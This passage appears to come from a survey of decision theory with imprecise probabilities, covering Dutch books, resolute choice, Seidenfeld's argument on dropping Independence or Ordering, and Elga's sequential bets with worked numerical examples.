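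To rule these preferences out, Gustafsson lets a coin decide which of the two choices the agent will face. If she follows her preferences, her overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. If she makes the opposite choice each time, her chances are exactly the same. Her preferences are strict, so in each case she would pay a small fee to follow them, and she ends up with the same chances, less the fee. The argument also requires that a strict preference survives some small worsening of the preferred option, and that a prospect is better if it improves every outcome without changing the chances. A critic who rejects the reduction must still accept that the agent pays the fee, but can say that the cheaper plan was never an option for her.

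Expected utility theory needs an even stronger version of independence, on which a strict preference between two options always remains when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Gustafsson shows that the weaker versions are not enough by constructing a deliberately implausible theory that satisfies them and the other standard axioms but is not expected utility theory. In it, chances of a "cancelling" outcome offset chances of a good one. His argument for the stronger version assumes completeness and transitivity, and he doubts that an argument of this type can establish completeness. An agent who follows E-admissibility can therefore reject his argument even if she accepts the reduction.

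### Bets before and after learning

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called an agent's prices coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against her, and proved that coherent prices obey the rules of probability. His result extends to called-off bets, in which the buyer gets her money back if some condition fails.

For example, suppose an agent will buy or sell bets at her stated prices. Her price is 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if tomorrow's forecast predicts rain, and 0.30 for a bet that pays 1 if the forecast predicts rain and it does rain. Coherence then requires a price of 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains and is called off if the forecast doesn't predict rain. If she sets that price at 0.50 instead, a bookmaker can buy the called-off bet from her, sell her the bet on both events for 0.30, and buy half a unit of the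 bet on the forecast from her for 0.25. She then loses 0.05 whatever happens.

All these trades take place before the forecast. As Seidenfeld points out in his 2007 tutorial, called-off bets correspond only to normal form decisions. They constrain the prices the agent sets in advance for a bet that depends on the forecast, but not the price she sets after hearing it. If she prices the called-off bet at 0.60 and then, after a forecast of rain, prices a bet on rain at 0.50, she is coherent at both times. So de Finetti's theory does not require her to learn by Bayes's rule. This makes the defence of expected utility incomplete, because it needs her later probabilities to match the ones in her plan.

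A bookmaker can try to close the gap by trading at both times. He sells this agent the called-off bet for 0.60 and, if the forecast predicts rain, buys it back for 0.50. He also sells her, for 0.05, a bet that pays 0.10 if the forecast predicts rain. Again she loses 0.05 in every case. But if she foresees her later price, she can refuse the first trades. To show that her way of learning is irrational even if she refuses, he has to assume that her later price should match her earlier one, and someone who rejects the reduction disputes that assumption.

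Arguments of this type may still improve on Hammond's. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Katie Steele (2010) criticizes his consequentialist argument and offers one in the style of a Dutch book over time, which she thinks serves his aims better. She notes that some philosophers deny that sure losses matter so much.

### Keeping to the plan

McClennen's proposal, *resolute choice*, restores the agreement without requiring Independence. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out because it is her plan. In the original coin tree, a resolute Γ-maximin agent takes f after heads and g after tails, so she gets the hedge without an umpire to hold her to it. She keeps Hammond's consequentialism but gives up his consistency premise, because after heads she takes f, although she would take h if that choice were her whole problem.

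Suppose the coin lands heads. By her own rule, the sure 0.4 is now better than f, because the bet on tails that made f part of a hedge can no longer pay her anything. She had an excellent reason to adopt the plan, but it was a reason to want both halves together, and only one is left. McClennen can answer that agents who keep to such plans do better on average than agents who don't. That is a reason to be resolute, if she can be, but it doesn't make f the better choice by the standard she still applies to every other bet. Hammond's point about memory also applies, since two agents with the same options and evidence may have to choose differently because of branches that neither can now reach.

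Resolution is less demanding for an agent who follows E-admissibility than for one who follows Γ-maximin. If she follows E-admissibility, every step of a plan she accepts at the start will still be acceptable to her later, so she never has to take an option that her rule forbids in order to keep to the plan. An agent who follows Γ-maximin sometimes does have to take such an option. Huntley and Troffaes observe that only her own resolution holds her to the plan, and suggest that one could accept a normal form solution only where she cannot change her mind, for instance because she has told other people in advance what to do.

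## Whether giving up Independence is worse than giving up Ordering

Seidenfeld rejects the reduction to normal form, so he cannot fault an agent merely for departing from the plan she would have chosen at the start. He can still test whether her choices are consistent by comparing how she works through two trees step by step. Suppose the second tree is the same as the first, except that one late choice point offers a new option that she ranks as exactly equal to the old one. If she chooses differently at the start of the second tree, her choices seem inconsistent, and this objection doesn't depend on a plan she couldn't carry out.

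Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, used a test of this kind to decide which axiom to give up, and recommended dropping Ordering. Dropping Independence is a more familiar way to allow for the choices people make in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did this in their prospect theory. According to the *Editors' Note* on the discussion that followed, Seidenfeld tried to show that dropping Independence leads to a "sequential incoherence" that Levi's theory avoids.

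### Swapping options of equal rank

The bets from the coin tree can illustrate the argument, though the example is not Seidenfeld's. A Γ-maximin agent, who ranks options by their lowest expected utility, again gives E a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. She can take a sure 0.4 or watch a coin flip. After heads she will choose between f and a sure 0.2, and after tails between g and a sure 0.2. She knows she will take the bet in either case, since f and g are each worth at least 0.25. Together they form the hedge, worth 0.5, so she chooses the flip over the sure 0.4.

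Now replace f with a sure 0.25. She ranks the two as equal, both before the flip and after heads. But the swap changes her first choice:

| Tree | After heads she takes | After tails she takes | Lowest value of the flip | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | f | g | 0.50 | the flip |
| f replaced | sure 0.25 | g | 0.25 | sure 0.4 |
| f and g replaced | sure 0.25 | sure 0.25 | 0.25 | sure 0.4 |

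One swap is enough, because g is part of a hedge only when it is combined with f. In all three trees she would have made the same choices if she had picked a whole plan at the start, so the difference between normal and extensive form doesn't matter here. The trouble arises because she violates Independence by ranking f and 0.25 as equal on their own but not when each is mixed with g.

Agents with exact probabilities can fail the test too. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz gives an example in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995), based on a variant of Allais's problem. An agent prefers $1 million for sure to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. She must take one of two routes, and on either route she wins nothing unless a random event with probability 0.11 occurs. If it occurs on the first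 route, she chooses between $1 million for sure and the 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it occurs on the second, she chooses between the same 10/11 chance and nothing. The second route also costs her a small fee, whatever happens.

She foresees that she would take the sure million on the first route, so that route gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. She takes the second route instead, because it gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, less the fee. If we replace the 10/11 chance on the second route with the sum of money she ranks as equal to it, perhaps $600,000 or $700,000, that route gives her an 11% chance of a sum well below $1 million, and she switches to the first.

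In the original version of this tree, an agent who takes the second route is also bound to wish for a while that she had taken the first. If the event does not occur, she has paid the fee for nothing. If it does occur, either option on the first route would have been better than both of the options she now has. McClennen answered that the regret need not last, since she may go on to win $5 million from a gamble she would have turned down on the first route. Rabinowicz reads Seidenfeld's argument as depending on the swap, not on the regret.

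### Why Levi's theory passes

An agent who follows E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best for at least one probability in her set, also chooses the flip in the first coin tree and the sure 0.4 in the last. She still passes the test, because she is not indifferent between f and a sure 0.25. Their expected utilities are equal only if the probability of E is 0.25, and f is better for every other probability in the set. If offered just these two, she may choose either, and she still may if the sure amount rises to 0.26. If she were indifferent, the extra 0.01 would make her choose the sure amount.

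An agent who gives up Ordering treats two options as equal only if they have the same expected utility under every probability in her set. Swapping such options in a plan doesn't change the plan's expected utility under any of those probabilities, so it gives her no reason to change her first choice. The Γ-maximin agent can't use this defence, because she has a complete ranking in which f and 0.25 are tied.

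Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld see a similar contrast in their review of the axioms behind expected utility. They find that Independence is needed to prevent a form of Dutch book in sequential problems, and they focus mostly on what happens when an agent lacks a complete ranking.

### Does the test assume Independence?

Hammond and McClennen both commented on Seidenfeld's 1988 paper. In *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), Hammond defended expected utility theory against any weakening, so he would keep both axioms. His general argument for Ordering depends on the reduction to normal form, and Seidenfeld has an answer to it. In *Ordering and Independence* (1988), McClennen would keep Ordering and drop Independence, and he thought Seidenfeld's test begged the question. Someone who violates Independence already denies that a lottery always keeps its value when one of its prizes is replaced by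 another she values equally. She has no obvious reason to accept the same principle for replacements at choice points.

In his rejoinder, Seidenfeld tried to derive the principle from things that such an agent does accept. One is Ordering, applied to plans. The other is backward induction, by which she counts a plan as available only if she expects to carry it out. He also assumed that her preferences stay stable throughout. The proof runs as follows:

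1. Take two plans that differ at a single choice point, where one plan selects o and the other selects an equally good option o′. Offer the agent both plans and a third that is worse than either. On reaching the choice point she may take o or o′, so both plans are permissible at the start.
2. Since both are permissible in the same problem, by Ordering she ranks them as equal.
3. Equality is transitive, so plans remain equal after any number of such swaps. By Ordering, if one of two equal plans is permissible, so is the other.

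Rabinowicz argues that the first step fails. He uses the Allais gambles, but the same argument works with the coin bets. Suppose that after heads a Γ-maximin agent can choose between f and a sure 0.25, while after tails she automatically gets g. Her only alternative to the flip is a sure 0.2. Whether both plans are permissible depends on what she expects to do after heads, when her two options are tied.

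She might expect to keep to whichever plan she has begun unless a better option appears. Then she can carry out either plan, but only the one with f is permissible, because it is worth 0.50 and the one with the sure amount is worth 0.25, so the proof cannot continue. Or she might regard both choices after heads as equally likely. Then neither plan is available, because she cannot count on completing it, and again the proof cannot continue.

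Rabinowicz also considers a looser standard, on which a plan is available if the agent might carry it out. The agent then values each plan by what she can expect after starting it. If she is equally likely to take f or the sure amount after heads, both plans are worth 0.375, so both are permissible and the first step succeeds. But Ordering is no longer plausible, because the value of a plan now depends on which other options are available. If f is removed, the value of the plan with the sure amount falls to 0.25. If the alternative to the flip were worth 0.3, the plan with the sure amount would be permissible with f available and impermissible without it.

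When the debate resumed in 2000, Seidenfeld replied that Rabinowicz had given too little weight to the assumption of stable preferences. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, tried to answer this by clarifying what stability means. In the coin example, the agent ranks f and 0.25 as equal both before the flip and after heads, so in one sense her preferences are stable. But before the flip she strictly prefers to take f after heads, because g is still a possible result, and once the coin lands heads she no longer cares. If stability requires these two attitudes to match, her preferences are unstable. That requirement is very close to Independence, though, and McClennen's complaint applies to it as well.

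Seidenfeld's last reply in the exchange was that an agent who gives up Independence can face a sequential problem in which two conditional options are both permissible even though she strictly prefers one of them. This is true of the Γ-maximin agent, who may take f or 0.25 after heads. But the objection is awkward for a defender of Levi to make, because in the original coin tree E-admissibility permits the sure 0.4 after both results, although the hedge has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. The two cases differ in that Levi's agent never ranked the sure 0.4 as equal to either bet.

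### Predicting what one will do at a tie

Katie Steele thinks that most of this debate missed the best part of Seidenfeld's argument. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, she says the argument depends mainly on how to model future choices between branches that the agent ranks as equal, and she finds it much more persuasive when read this way.

The coin bets suggest why. Suppose the alternative to the flip is again a sure 0.4, and the agent faces the tie between f and 0.25 after heads. If she expects to take f, the flip is worth 0.50 and she chooses it. If she expects to take the sure amount, the flip is worth 0.25, and if she thinks the two equally likely, it is worth 0.375, so in either case she takes the 0.4. She therefore can't make her first choice until she has predicted what she will do at a point where, by her own standards, neither option is better. An expected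 utility maximizer never needs such a prediction, because tied options add the same amount to any plan. Levi's agent doesn't need one either when two options have the same expected utility under every probability.

The Γ-maximin agent could settle ties in favour of the plan she started with. This is much less demanding than resolute choice, since she never has to take an option she ranks lower. But the policy fails if the sure amount rises even slightly. At 0.2501 instead of 0.25, she no longer has a tie to settle and will take the money after heads. The flip then drops in value from 0.50 to just over 0.25, and she no longer chooses it. An increase of 0.0001 at a later choice point has left her 0.10 worse off overall. This seems harder to excuse than violating an abstract substitution principle, although she can still say that the better plan was not available to her.

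### Elga's two bets

Levi's theory has a sequential problem of its own. The philosopher Adam Elga describes an agent who receives two offers, one after the other. The first bet loses 10 if some hypothesis H is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. She knows from the start that both offers are coming, and her beliefs about H do not change in between. Suppose that her probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8, and write p for any one of them:

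| Bets taken | If H | If not H | Expected utility | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| First only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Second only | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

If she chose a whole plan, E-admissibility would never let her refuse both bets, because taking both pays 5 for certain. If she decides on the bets one at a time, she may refuse each of them. She may refuse the first because H might have a probability of 0.8, which makes that bet worth −5, and the second because H might have a probability of 0.1, which makes that bet worth −7.5. She may still refuse both if she looks ahead, because if she expects to refuse the second bet whatever she does about the first, refusing the first is still better at a probability of 0.8.

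In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) concludes that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. An agent with one probability for H can't refuse both of Elga's bets, since the probability would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. Elga's example has the same pattern as the coin tree but no coin, and an agent who refuses both bets now passes up a certain gain.

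Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that Elga discusses only E-admissibility, one of the more permissive rules, and gives no proof that stricter rules fail. He also finds no independent support for the claim that refusing both bets is irrational. Elga concedes that he has "no additional arguments" for it and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. The claim also does not follow from the principle that one should not choose an option when another is sure to be better, because the agent never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither. At the first offer she chooses only whether to take the first bet, and by the second offer she has already made that choice.

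Chandler then weakens Elga's principle slightly. In his version, an agent must take at least one bet if she also knows her own beliefs, is certain that they will not change with respect to H, remembers what she has done and is certain that she will choose rationally later. He proves that Γ-maximin always satisfies this version. Suppose, for example, that her probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. If she refuses the first bet, she will also refuse the second, because it may be worth −7.5, and she will end up with 0. If she takes the first bet, she will also take the second, because the first alone may be worth −5 and the two together guarantee 5. She prefers 5 to 0, so she takes both.

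E-admissibility violates even the weaker principle, and so do Maximality and interval dominance, which permit everything that E-admissibility permits. This reverses the result of Seidenfeld's test, because the rule that keeps Ordering now does better than the rule that gives it up. Chandler thinks a good argument for the weaker principle would help decide between the rules, but he does not offer one. Bradley and Steele (2014) defend imprecise probabilities more directly in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that an agent who has them can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

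E-admissibility permits Elga's agent to take both bets. The charge is that it doesn't require her to take even one. Levi's theory has further tests for choosing among E-admissible options, and one of them may supply this requirement. Suppose she uses Γ-maximin as the further test. She will then treat the second bet just as the Γ-maximin agent does, so taking the first bet leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, whatever the probability of H. E-admissibility now requires her to take the first bet, and she goes on to take the second.

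But the same addition brings back Seidenfeld's problem. Between f and a sure 0.25 she may still take either, but she would now take 0.26 over f, and f over 0.24. So in choices between two options she treats f and 0.25 as tied, yet replacing f with 0.25 in the coin tree changes her first choice from the flip to the sure 0.4. Levi could answer that she is not really indifferent, because the second test only settles what expected utility leaves open. Her other choices give some evidence for this, since she will refuse the 0.26 and take one of the bets if g is also available. But when her only options are f and the sure amount, she behaves exactly like the Γ-maximin agent.
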